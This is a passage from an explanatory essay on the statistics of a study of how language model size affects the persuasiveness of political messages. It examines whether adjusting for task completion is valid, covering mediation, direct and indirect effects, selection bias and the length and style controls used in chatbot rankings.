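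The following invented example shows how much this could matter. Every message is legible, on topic and equally forceful, and a message arguing for the correct side moves readers by 6 points. The models differ only in how often they argue for the wrong side.

| Messages on the wrong side | Average task completion score | Persuasive effect if wrong-side messages do nothing | Persuasive effect if they move readers 6 points the other way |
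|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| One quarter | 2.75 | 4.5 | 3 |
| One half | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 2 | 0 | −6 |

Even if all the models argued equally well, wrong-side messages could produce much of the steep rise that Hackenburg and colleagues found near the top of the score range. Gibberish would produce a flatter curve, because each unreadable message lowers a model's score by three points, while a wrong-side message lowers it by one.

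Taking the correct side is still not a confounder, because keeping track of an instruction is a skill that probably improves with model size, and it changes the outcome. But it is a different skill from arguing well, and a combined score can't show how much each contributed. One could also argue that a message for the wrong side isn't an attempt at the assigned task, which would be a reason to exclude it rather than adjust for it.

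### Ratings of message quality

Task completion measures only whether a message meets basic requirements. A rating of how good the argument is can come close to measuring persuasiveness itself, so it may not be a better variable to adjust for.

The problem is clearest when the same readers rate the messages and report the opinions used as the outcome. People may rate a message more highly because it changed their minds, which would make the rating partly a consequence of the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues classify such a rating as a bad control (model 17 in the 2020 version of their guide, model 18 in the published version). Comparing messages with equal ratings would mean comparing messages that had persuaded people about equally, which could hide most of a real advantage of larger models.

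They note an exception when X has no effect on Y. Controlling for a consequence of Y then won't create a false effect, so the adjusted analysis can still test whether the effect is zero. This wouldn't justify controlling for quality ratings, because model size probably also affects them in ways that don't involve persuasion. A reader may rate a larger model's message more highly for its polish without being persuaded by it. The rating is then a common effect of size and persuasion, and controlling for it can create an association between them even if size has no effect on persuasion.

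Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem because their task completion score did not depend on readers' opinions. After giving their opinions, readers also guessed who had written the message, with options such as a student, a political activist or an AI language model. Adjusting for these guesses would have been risky, because someone who found the message convincing might be more likely to choose the activist.

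Using separate raters would prevent a reader's change of opinion from affecting the rating, but the adjustment could still be partly circular. If the raters judge how convincing each message is, they are measuring nearly the same thing as the experiment. Adjusting for a perfect rating of this kind would remove the association between model size and persuasion, whatever had caused it, so the result would not explain why larger models write more convincing messages.

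Researchers would learn more from a narrower measure, such as the number of distinct reasons in a message, whether it answers an obvious objection or, as in the later conversation experiments, the number of fact-checkable claims. These measures describe the text without assuming that it persuades. But increasing model size may improve these features too, so adjusting for them is still overcontrol when estimating the total effect of size.

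### Task completion as a proxy for skill in argument

If the score is a proxy, it correlates with an unmeasured skill in argument that accounts for most of the persuasive effect. This is plausible because a model good enough at arguing an issue to anticipate objections is also unlikely to drift off topic or argue for the wrong side.

This matches model 12 in the guide by Cinelli and colleagues, which has the same structure as the staff badge in the wage example. If task completion is such a proxy, adjusting for it is still overcontrol, but the result no longer suggests that larger models were persuasive because their text was readable and relevant. Maximizers in the comparison with human persuaders might be similar, since words such as "absolutely" could merely accompany a confident and well-organized argument.

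Task completion can't be only a proxy. It must have some effect of its own among the weakest models, because illegible text would fail to persuade however good the reasons behind it were. It is more plausible as a proxy among models that score close to 3.

A rough calculation could test whether failed messages explain why lower-scoring models are less persuasive. A model that averages 2.9 has lost three points over its 30 messages. Even if it lost them on three messages that argued for the wrong side and moved readers just as far in the wrong direction, its persuasive effect would fall by only 20%. If models scoring 2.9 are much less than 80% as persuasive as those scoring 3, their successful messages must also be weaker, and the score must reflect something about these models besides failed messages.

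The readings also make different predictions about other comparisons:

| Comparison | Confounder | Mediator | Proxy for skill in argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller models with the same training text and a suitable tuning recipe, without adjustment | Little or no advantage for larger models | Advantage for larger models | Advantage for larger models |
| Messages from larger and smaller models that all score 3 | Little or no advantage | Little or no advantage | Advantage for larger models |
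| A failed message before and after someone corrects only its errors | Large gain | Large gain | Small gain |

Each prediction assumes that only one reading is true, but the truth could easily be a mixture. The family check gives some evidence about how models with the same training text compare. Larger models kept their advantage within families, which favors the mediator and proxy readings over the confounder reading.

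The evidence is weaker on whether task completion is a mediator or a proxy. The frontier models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which weakly suggests that size adds little once a model can do the task reliably. However, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain from better arguments.

Researchers could use the published messages to compare those that score 3 more directly. They would have to compare successful messages on the same issue, because a small model's successes may come mostly from the issues with simpler instructions, and persuasive effects differ across issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. This leaves at most three messages per model for each comparison.

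## What the size coefficient estimates after adjustment

There is more than one effect of size apart from task completion, and the adjusted slope, b′, estimates any of them only under strong assumptions. With 24 models, the estimate would be imprecise even if every assumption held.

### Four effects of model size

Statisticians define these effects through potential outcomes, the results that would follow from different interventions. Here X is a model's size, M is its task completion score and Y is its persuasive effect. Y(x) is the persuasive effect the model would have if its developer had built it at size x, and M(x) is the score it would have at that size. Y(x, m) is the persuasive effect it would have at size x if someone also fixed its score at m. x₀ is a small size, x₁ is a large one, and E is an average over models.

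| Effect | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)] | The change in persuasion when a model grows and its score changes as it normally would |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(x₁, m)] − E[Y(x₀, m)] | The change when a model grows while someone holds its score at m |
| Natural direct | E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)] | The change when a model grows but keeps the score it would have had when small |
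| Natural indirect | E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)] | The change when a model stays small but gets the score it would have had when large |

The statistician James Robins was studying controlled direct effects by 1986. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the main concepts of direct effect to his early papers and explains that these concepts differ in what it means for the second variable to remain "unchanged".

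*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) illustrates the difference with a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for them only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug they would take no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. But if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose of aspirin is positive.

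Skill in argument may depend on task completion in the same way, since good reasons can't persuade anyone if the text around them is gibberish. Suppose that half of a small model's messages are gibberish and persuade nobody, while the other half move readers by 4 points. A large model never writes gibberish, and its messages move readers by 6 points. The small model's persuasive effect is then 2 points and the large model's is 6. These invented numbers give the following effects:

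| Effect of size | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Controlled direct, if neither model writes gibberish | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| Controlled direct, if half of each model's messages are gibberish | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Controlled direct, if both write only gibberish | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Natural direct | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | 4 − 2 | 2 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 3 points, one less than the total effect. The remaining point arises because better arguments increase persuasion more when all of a model's messages are readable. Pearl shows that the two effects always add up to the total in linear models, but not in general.

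This makes it hard to say what share of the larger model's 4-point advantage is due to task completion. The gap would shrink by 2 points if the small model completed the task as reliably as the large one, and by 3 if the large model completed it as unreliably as the small one. Both are reasonable answers, but a regression with a single coefficient for size can't represent both.

The controlled direct effect at a score of 3 is the most useful of these quantities for forecasting, because the frontier models in the experiment already had that score. Pearl gives a more general reason for wanting a direct effect. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. The pill's total effect on clots therefore depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, while its direct effect is the same in populations with different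 birth rates.

The total effect of size in the persuasion experiment depends on how often the small models failed, and so partly on which small models Hackenburg and colleagues chose and how they tuned them. A direct effect at a score of 3 would be more useful for comparing two models that both write competently, but the adjusted slope may not estimate it well.

### What the regression has to assume

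For b′ to equal a controlled direct effect, four conditions have to hold:

1. Nothing unmeasured affects both model size and persuasion.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both task completion and persuasion.
3. The regression has the right shape, and the direct effect of size is the same at every score.
4. The score measures task completion accurately.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Even if developers chose each model's size at random, the scores would still depend on many things besides size. Pearl notes that researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect if they randomize both the cause and the mediator. In their persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomize model size or the scores.

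Bullock and Green (2021) report in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* that almost every issue of a leading journal of social or personality psychology contains this kind of adjustment. Statisticians have objected for decades that the method relies on implausible assumptions, but researchers have largely ignored them. Bullock and Green recommend testing mechanisms through the design of the experiment instead. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Bullock and Green's paper when they warn that mediation is difficult to establish.

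Two unmeasured factors could easily violate the second condition. Good training text might make a model's messages both cleaner and more convincing. General language ability might do the same, and it raises another problem because it probably increases with size.

According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), in most settings researchers can't work out natural direct and indirect effects if the cause itself changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Language ability fits that description because more parameters improve it, and it in turn improves both task completion and persuasion.

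Just measuring ability and adding it to the regression wouldn't solve the problem. The second condition fails if ability is left out, but including it also removes the part of size's direct effect that works through better arguments. Statisticians have methods that take the two steps separately, though these still require a good measure of ability.

Pearl credits Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland with pointing out another difficulty with natural effects. To calculate them, a researcher needs to know how much aspirin the same patient would take with and without the drug, but can observe only one of these. Likewise, nobody can observe how often Claude 3 Opus would have gone off topic if Anthropic had built it with 7 billion parameters. The nearest substitute is a smaller model from the same family, but using one still requires assuming that the two models differ only in size.

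### Three ways for the slope to shrink

The examples below use simple, invented equations, so every effect is known. They show what happens when the assumptions hold and when they fail. The noise terms are independent of one another and of X.

| Example | Equations | Total effect of size | Direct effect of size with the score held fixed | Size coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | M = 0.8X + noise; Y = 3M | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
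| Score as a by-product | L = X + noise; T = L + noise; Y = 2L | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Hidden common cause | M = X + U + noise; Y = X + M + 2U | 2 | 1 | 0 |

#### Complete mediation

Each unit of size adds 0.8 to the score, and each point of the score adds 3 to persuasion, so each unit of size adds 2.4 to persuasion in total. In a regression of persuasion on both size and the score, the coefficient is 3 for the score and 0 for size.

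The zero coefficient correctly estimates the direct effect of size but not its total effect. This is a result of overcontrol, which more data would not fix.

#### Score as a by-product

Here L is skill in argument, which grows with size and is the only direct cause of persuasion. T is the task completion score, which reflects skill but has no effect on opinions. The noise variance is 1 for L and 0.25 for T.

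Among models of the same size, skill has a variance of 1 and the score has a variance of 1.25, so a model that scores one point higher than its size predicts is, on average, 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 points more skilled than its size predicts. The best guess of a model's skill is therefore

X + 0.8(T − X) = 0.2X + 0.8T

Persuasion is twice the skill, so the regression gives 0.4X + 1.6T. The size coefficient has fallen from 2 to 0.4. The score causes nothing, so none of the effect of size comes from better task completion, and correcting a small model's spelling would not make it more persuasive. But the score's coefficient is large, so someone who took the result at face value would attribute 80% of the effect of size to task completion.

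The research methods blog Data Colada considers this kind of error very likely in practice. Mediators that researchers leave out usually correlate with the one they include, so the analysis attributes the omitted mediators' effects to the included one. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured five other features of the text, but none captures how strong a message's reasons are.

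#### Hidden common cause

U could be the quality of the training text. It is unrelated to size in this example, but it improves both the score and persuasion. X, U and the noise each have a variance of 1.

A small model can match a large model's score only if it was lucky in some way, either in its training text or in the noise. Since the two have the same variance, half of its surplus over the expected score comes from U on average. The best guess of U is therefore (M − X) ÷ 2, and substituting this into the equation for persuasion gives

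Y = X + M + 2 × (M − X) ÷ 2 = 2M

After adjustment, the coefficient on size is 0, although size has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 2. The coefficient on the score is 2, twice the score's real effect. The adjustment makes small models look better than they are because it compares large models with small ones that had unusually good training text. The talented office workers without degrees caused the same problem in the wage example.

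Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021), in *To adjust or not to adjust?*, derived a general formula for this bias. Let a be the effect of size on the score, g the effect of U on the score and h the effect of U on persuasion. If all the variances are 1,

size coefficient after adjustment = direct effect − a × g × h ÷ (g² + 1)

In the example, a and g are 1 and h is 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0. The fraction g ÷ (g² + 1) is largest when g is 1, so the bias is as large as it can be for these values of a and h. The bias can also go in the other direction, since some kinds of tuning might make a model follow instructions more reliably but write more blandly. If h were −2, the size coefficient after adjustment would be 2, and the direct effect would look twice as large as it is.

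The unadjusted slope gives the right total effect in this example because U is unrelated to size. If larger models also tend to have better training text, both slopes can be wrong. In a numerical example by Groenwold and colleagues, the true total effect is 0.28. The estimate is 0.42 without adjustment, which is 50% too high, and 0.03 with adjustment, which is close to no effect.

Groenwold and colleagues also show that such adjustments can reduce bias. They examined a study of blood sugar and blood pressure in which researchers measured body mass index two months after blood sugar. They tried 100,000 combinations of plausible effects, and adjusting for body mass index gave less bias than not adjusting in 82.7% of them. Adjustment works well when an earlier confounder strongly affects both the cause and the outcome, but badly when much of the cause's effect passes through the mediator, as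 it probably does in the persuasion study.

All three examples can produce the published pattern, in which the size slope shrinks toward zero and the coefficient on task completion is significant. The regression therefore can't distinguish between them, even though the direct effect of size is 0 in the first, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

### How much 24 models can tell us

So far the examples have ignored sampling error. In a real study, adjusting for task completion makes the estimated size slope less precise, because the regression can use only the differences in size that task completion doesn't predict. Cinelli and colleagues make the general point that a control can reduce precision by leaving less variation in the cause.

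Adjusting for the score multiplies the standard error of the size slope by 1 ÷ √(1 − r²), other things being equal, where r is the correlation between the logarithm of model size and the score. The published interval for the unadjusted slope of 1.26 implies a standard error of about 0.31, so any slope below about 0.61 would have been non-significant even without an adjustment.

Part of that standard error comes from differences between the ten issues, which a correlation between size and completion needn't make any worse. The slope's standard deviation of 0.87 across issues contributes about 0.87 ÷ √10 = 0.28. That leaves about 0.15 for the comparison between models. The following table gives the smallest slope that would be significant, depending on how much of the error grows:

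| Correlation between size and score | Growth factor | Smallest significant slope if only the between-model error grows | Smallest significant slope if all the error grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 1.06 | 1.95 |

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues call the association between model size and task completion strong. At a correlation of 0.9, two thirds of the original slope could remain without being statistically significant even in the more favorable column, and all of it could in the less favorable one.

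These figures are rough. Task completion also explains some of the differences in persuasiveness between models, which makes the estimate more precise. But unless the adjustment also reduces the variation between issues, that variation alone would make any slope below about 0.54 (more than 40% of the original slope) non-significant.

Suppose that the true adjusted slope is 0.63, half the original, and that an estimate must reach 0.85 to be significant. The study would then have only about a 31% chance of detecting a direct effect of this size.

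Failing to find a significant slope is therefore weak evidence that the slope is zero. To show that it is close to zero, researchers would first have to decide which slopes are too small to matter. They might choose a cutoff of 0.2, since a slope of that size adds less than half a point of persuasion for each tenfold increase in parameters. The whole 95% interval would then have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so it could be at most about a third as wide as the interval around the unadjusted slope.

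Treating non-significance as zero also makes it easier to "explain away" an effect in a smaller study by adding a mediator, because with less data the remaining slope is less likely to reach significance. With half as many models, Hackenburg and colleagues would have been more likely to find no significant size effect after adjustment, whatever the effect's true cause.

The slope itself reportedly shrank after adjustment, so the loss of significance isn't due only to a wider interval. But the decrease is also an estimate with a margin of error, and a slope can lose significance without changing significantly. To test the change, researchers would have to calculate an interval for the difference between the slopes before and after adjustment, b and b′, accounting for the fact that both come from the same data.

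The comparison also depends heavily on models that score near 3, because that is mostly where models of very different sizes have similar scores. Very small models often fail the task and frontier models never do, so the regression can compare them at the same score only by relying on a fitted line. The unadjusted curve seems to flatten for the models near 3, so a small b′ may partly reflect diminishing returns to size among competent models.

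### Curved relationships and a coarse score

The simplified adjustment uses a straight-line term, c × task completion, but the relationship between completion and persuasion is strongly curved. The five invented models below, each ten times as large as the one before, show how misleading this can be.

| Relative size | Task completion score | Persuasive effect if only completion matters | Persuasive effect if completion does nothing |
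|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 6 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 6 | 4 |

When only task completion affects persuasion, persuasion stays at zero up to a completion score of 2, then rises by 6 points for each point above that. Size has no direct effect. But a regression with linear terms for log size and the completion score estimates a slope of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in size, the same as without the adjustment, and a coefficient of zero for the score.

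In the case where task completion has no effect on persuasion, larger models persuade more because their arguments are better, and argument quality happens to level off at the same model size as the completion score. The estimated slope is 1 point per tenfold increase in size before adjusting for the score. After adjustment, the coefficient is zero on size and 2 on the score. Persuasion levels off with argument quality, and a straight line in the logarithm of size can't, so the score fits the data better than size does even though it has no effect on persuasion.

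In both cases, the regression assigns the effect to the wrong variable. The published result looks more like the case in which task completion has no effect, since the size slope shrank and task completion remained significant. Ordinary mediation could produce the same result, so this explanation may not be the right one. But it is realistic, since a curve that levels off also fit persuasion best in the experiment.

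Researchers could replace both straight lines with flexible curves. If the adjusted result stayed the same, this worry would be much smaller. But each curve would add numbers to estimate from the same 24 models, which would make the interval around the size effect even wider.

The score is also a coarse measure, and errors in it tend to leave part of the mediated effect in the size coefficient. In the by-product example, suppose instead that L is a model's true task completion, that persuasion depends only on L, and that T is an imperfect measurement of L. Size then has no direct effect, but its adjusted coefficient is still 0.4. If the variance of the measurement error rose from 0.25 to 1, the coefficient would be 1, half of the total effect.

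Measurement error of this kind would make b′ too large, whereas a hidden common cause such as good training text would make it too small. We can't assume that the two biases cancel out. The error also may not be random, since GPT-4 might be less accurate at identifying which side a confused message supports, and small models write more confused messages. The mistakes would then vary with model size and could bias b′ in either direction.

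The top of the scale causes a different problem, because the score can't register improvement beyond 3. If larger models' arguments improve past that point, the gain can still show up in b′. But if models with better arguments also have slightly higher average scores, the regression may attribute part of the gain to task completion, as it did in the by-product example.

### Which claims the adjustment supports

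In their published abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues claim only what the adjustment supports. They report that the size slope shrank and lost significance, which is a regression result that requires no causal assumptions. The phrase "potential mediator" means only that mediation is possible.

Stronger claims require evidence that the adjustment can't supply:

| Claim | What it would also require |
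|---|---|
| Size has no effect on persuasion except through task completion | A narrow interval around zero, and good reason to rule out hidden common causes of completion and persuasion |
| Task completion accounts for most of the larger models' advantage | Evidence that completion itself persuades readers, and is not just a sign of skill in argument |
| The larger models' advantage is spurious | Evidence of a common cause of size and persuasion |
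| Making competent models larger won't make them more persuasive | A precise comparison of models that already score 3 |

The preprint's "only to the extent" claim belongs in the first row. The claim about competent models is different, because it could be true even if the adjusted slope were badly biased. Bocconi University makes a version of it in its summary, saying that once a model can write a solid, relevant argument of 200 words, making it bigger "doesn't help much more". This is a claim about the controlled direct effect at a score of 3. The flattening curve and the similar results for Qwen1.5-7B and the frontier models give it some support, and neither depends on the adjustment.

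## Whether a failed message should count as an attempt to persuade

Even if task completion is a mediator, one could object that the total effect of model size includes things that have little to do with persuasion. This objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture.

### The case for leaving failures out

If the question is whether larger models argue better, failed messages provide little evidence. Gibberish shows that a model can't write English, and an essay on the wrong subject shows that it didn't follow its instructions, but neither shows much about how well it argues. If half of a small model's messages fail in these ways, its average effect drops by about half, and a larger model that fails less often will seem to argue better even if its arguments are no stronger.

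People who fear persuasive AI mostly fear that models will become more skilled at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues introduce their study with warnings from industry leaders that models may become more persuasive, and with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who ranked large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most concerning and plausible risks. The fear is unlikely to be about models learning to stay on topic, since the best models of 2024 already did.

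Refusals are the clearest example. If a developer trained a model to decline half of all political requests, its measured effect would fall by half, but its arguments would be as good as before. Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals from the examples they used for instruction-tuning, and they tuned the models partly because untuned ones carry out a persuasion task less reliably. These steps prevented some failures before the experiment, so adjusting for the rest afterwards seems consistent.

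### The case for counting them

One argument for counting failed messages is that producing a usable message is part of the capability. Hackenburg and colleagues chose short messages because voters encounter such texts in emails, advertisements and social media posts, and one of the concerns they mention is mass distribution. If someone posts thousands of messages without reading them and half are gibberish, the model is about half as useful to that person, whatever the reason for the gibberish.

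A model that refuses may be able to write a strong argument if prompted differently, so leaving out refusals can reveal an ability they hid. A model with 70 million parameters that writes gibberish probably can't write a better argument, and leaving out the gibberish mostly hides that inability.

The boundary between failing at the task and arguing badly is blurry too. If a message weighs both sides of assisted suicide and never commits to either, one rater might say it doesn't argue for the assigned side, while another might call it a weak attempt to do so. The raters' decision changes the model's failure count and how good its remaining messages look, but not how far all its messages, including failures, move readers on average.

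### Splitting the average effect

Let p be the share of a model's messages that complete the task, e₁ the average effect of those messages and e₀ the average effect of the failed ones. Then

average effect = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₀

Here a message completes the task if it scores 3 out of 3, and p is the proportion of a model's messages that do. Hackenburg and colleagues define task completion as a proportion of this kind in their introduction, but as the score from 0 to 3 in their methods section. A model's average score doesn't determine p, since an average of 2.5 is consistent with any p from 0.5 to about 0.83.

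The text of the article doesn't give separate effects for completed and failed messages, so the numbers below are invented. e₀ is assumed to be zero, which fits the finding that models with an average score of 2 or less were not persuasive.

| Model | p | e₁ | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Large | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The large model is ahead by 5 points. To find out how much of this comes from task completion, we can turn the small model into the large one in two steps, but the answer depends on which step comes first:

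| Order of the steps | Due to task completion | Due to better arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Raise p to 1, then e₁ to 9 | 4 (from 4 to 8) | 1 (from 8 to 9) |
| Raise e₁ to 9, then p to 1 | 4.5 (from 4.5 to 9) | 0.5 (from 4 to 4.5) |

Task completion accounts for either 80% or 90% of the gap. As with the natural direct and indirect effects, neither answer is more correct. One could average the two amounts and report 4.25, but that would be a convention rather than a finding about the models.

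If failed messages backfire, task completion accounts for more of the gap. For example, if they move readers 4 points in the wrong direction, the small model's average effect is 2 points and the gap is 7 points, of which task completion accounts for 6 or 6.5.

### Why completed messages are not a fair sample

If we throw away the failures and compare e₁ for the two models, 8 against 9, we are comparing a selection of the small model's messages, the ones it completed, with all of the large model's messages.

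The small model may have succeeded mainly on easy issues. Suppose that five of the ten issues come with simple instructions and readers who are open to persuasion, and the other five have neither. Each model writes 15 messages on each group of issues. The following invented results have the same p and e₁ as before:

| Issues | Small model, completed | Small model, e₁ | Large model, completed | Large model, e₁ |
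|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easy | 12 of 15 | 9 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| Five hard | 3 of 15 | 4 | 15 of 15 | 6 |
| All ten | 15 of 30 | 8 | 30 of 30 | 9 |

The large model is 3 points better on the easy issues and 2 points better on the hard ones, yet only 1 point better overall, because four fifths of the small model's completed messages are about easy issues. If both groups counted equally, the small model's e₁ would be 6.5 and the gap would be 2.5. If the issues with simple instructions were instead those on which readers rarely change their minds, the comparison would exaggerate the large model's advantage.

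Comparing messages on the same issue would remove this problem, but chance would still affect which messages the small model completes. Hackenburg and colleagues generated the messages at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word. A small model might therefore write a coherent message on one attempt and drift off topic on the next. If its coherent drafts also tend to have the best reasons, the completed messages will be better argued than its typical draft.

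The messages in the experiment varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, which gives an idea of how much this could matter. The better half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so in the extreme case where the small model completes exactly its strongest half, its e₁ would be about 2.7 points too high. Even a correlation of 0.3 between completing the task and arguing well would add about 0.8 points, most of the difference between 8 and 9.

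The small model's 15 completed messages would also have only about 180 readers, so its e₁ would have a margin of error of about 4 points if answers again have a standard deviation of 25.

Selection of this kind has distorted other measurements of AI models. Arena, a company that ranks models by how people use and judge them, records an example in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and models that were right the first time got no credit. In September 2026 Arena began to score every turn it could judge. The next month it made a similar change to its score for recovering from command-line errors, which had excluded sessions without errors.

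Both times, Arena replaced a score for selected cases with one that covers all cases. This is like going back from e₁ to the average effect, which avoids the selection problem but measures something broader than skill.

### Which number each user needs

The same two models can be 5 points apart, 1 point apart or 2.5 points apart, depending on what someone does with the messages:

| Use of the messages | Small model | Large model | Gap |
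|---|---|---|---|
| Post every draft | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Discard failures and post whatever is left | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Compare arguments on the same issues, all weighted equally | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 |

Someone who posts every message needs the average effect, including failures. The second row is for someone who checks the drafts first and doesn't mind which issues the usable messages cover. Someone who checks drafts but needs equal numbers of messages on all ten issues also needs the third row, and has to generate about five drafts for each usable message on a hard issue.

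Drafts are easy to generate but take work to check. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the messages, but anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it to write them instead. An imperfect check also lets some failures through. If it misses a tenth of them and passes every good message, 100 drafts from the small model yield 50 good messages and 5 failures, and the average effect of the posted messages is 7.3 instead of 8.

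A campaign could go further by testing its messages on a sample of readers and posting only the most persuasive. With a standard deviation of 3.42, the best of three messages would on average be about 2.9 points more persuasive than a typical one, if the campaign could identify it. The fitted line predicts the same gain for a tenfold increase in parameters.

A researcher who studies rhetoric would want the third comparison, with the effect of lucky drafts removed. In the example, removing it would lower the small model's figure and widen the gap. The adjusted slope in the published study seems meant for this kind of question, but it describes models with equal average scores. When those scores are below 3, failed messages still shrink any measured difference in skill.

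If both models always complete the task, there are no failed messages, so the choice between these uses doesn't matter. The argument over failed messages therefore mainly affects how to interpret the small models in the experiment, and matters much less for comparing today's leading models.

### How chatbot rankings adjust for length and style

People who rank chatbots have faced a similar choice. Longer answers and answers with more elaborate formatting tend to win comparisons, and it isn't obvious whether a ranking should reward length and formatting.

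#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change this rate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

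Their solution was a regression, which in simplified form is

log-odds of winning = model + difference in length + difficulty of the instruction

They estimated all three terms, then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompt changes.

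Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" and base their method on controlled direct effects, so they hold length fixed on purpose. They state the hypothetical question that the adjusted number is meant to answer, and they list as a limitation that the method suits only people who want to compare models as if their answers had the same length.

AlpacaEval's length adjustment had a further justification that Hackenburg and colleagues' adjustment lacks. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as a substitute for human judges, and developers could exploit its bias toward long answers in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. Correcting for that bias raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. In the persuasion experiment, the readers' opinions are the outcome of interest, so there is no biased judge to correct.

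Dubois and colleagues also found that adjusting for length can raise the score of a set of mostly failed answers. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7% without the adjustment and 25.9% with it, because the regression attributed the failures to their length and estimated the model's quality from the few good answers left intact.

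A penalty limits this by making the regression attribute poor results to the model first, and only what is left over to length. It reduced the doctored win rate to 12.2%. Another method, which averaged the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did worse, and the same trick raised its result by 40.8 points. Adjusting for task completion carries a similar risk, because it can discount a small model's failures and base its score on a few favorable cases.

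Adjusting for length does not remove all of its influence. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined right length.

#### Style control on Arena

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), people submit a request, see two anonymous answers, and vote on which is better. The platform turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which the chance that one language model beats another depends on the difference between their strengths.

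In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (first published in August 2024 as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists to this regression. Length had by far the largest influence. With style held equal, the compact models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the very large Llama-3.1-405B rose.

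The adjustment in Arena hurt some smaller models, apparently because they had gained votes through style. In the persuasion study, adjustment helped the small models because failed messages had lowered their scores.

Li and colleagues describe the style features as confounders, but add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". The length of an answer can't affect which model wrote it, so length fits the description of a mediator better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better in substance, as when a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and more useful. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emotional tone and similarly warned that positive answers may also be better ones.

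Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. In August 2025, however, it made unadjusted scores the default for its search ranking, after noticing that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 it used the same kind of regression to correct for voters favoring the answer on the left of the screen. That correction is much less controversial, because a model's abilities don't affect which side its answer appears on.

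Arena also became more explicit about the limits of style control when it introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026. It wrote that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", since formatting and prose help people understand an answer. It was more concerned that a polished answer could hide errors, so it began to check factual claims directly.

In the new ranking, an answer that makes no checkable claims, which is a bit like a failed message, ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. On accuracy alone, a model could do well by saying nothing useful, so Arena combines accuracy with human votes and gives accuracy a default weight of 25%. Users can choose whether to see the combined ranking. Persuasion researchers could likewise report p and e₁ separately and let readers decide how much each matters.

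Style control and length control are meant to estimate which model people or judges would prefer if the answers looked alike. That comparison is realistic when a user can make the answers look alike, and a single sentence in the prompt removes much of the difference in length. The corresponding comparison in the persuasion study involves a very small model that completes the task as reliably as Claude 3 Opus. Prompting is unlikely to produce such a model, so the adjusted slope is less useful than a length-controlled ranking would be to someone choosing between existing models.

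## Whether scale still matters when models hold conversations

The single-message experiment was too imprecise to show whether making a model larger still makes it more persuasive once it reliably writes readable text on the right topic and the right side. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people talked with a model instead of reading one message, provide better evidence.

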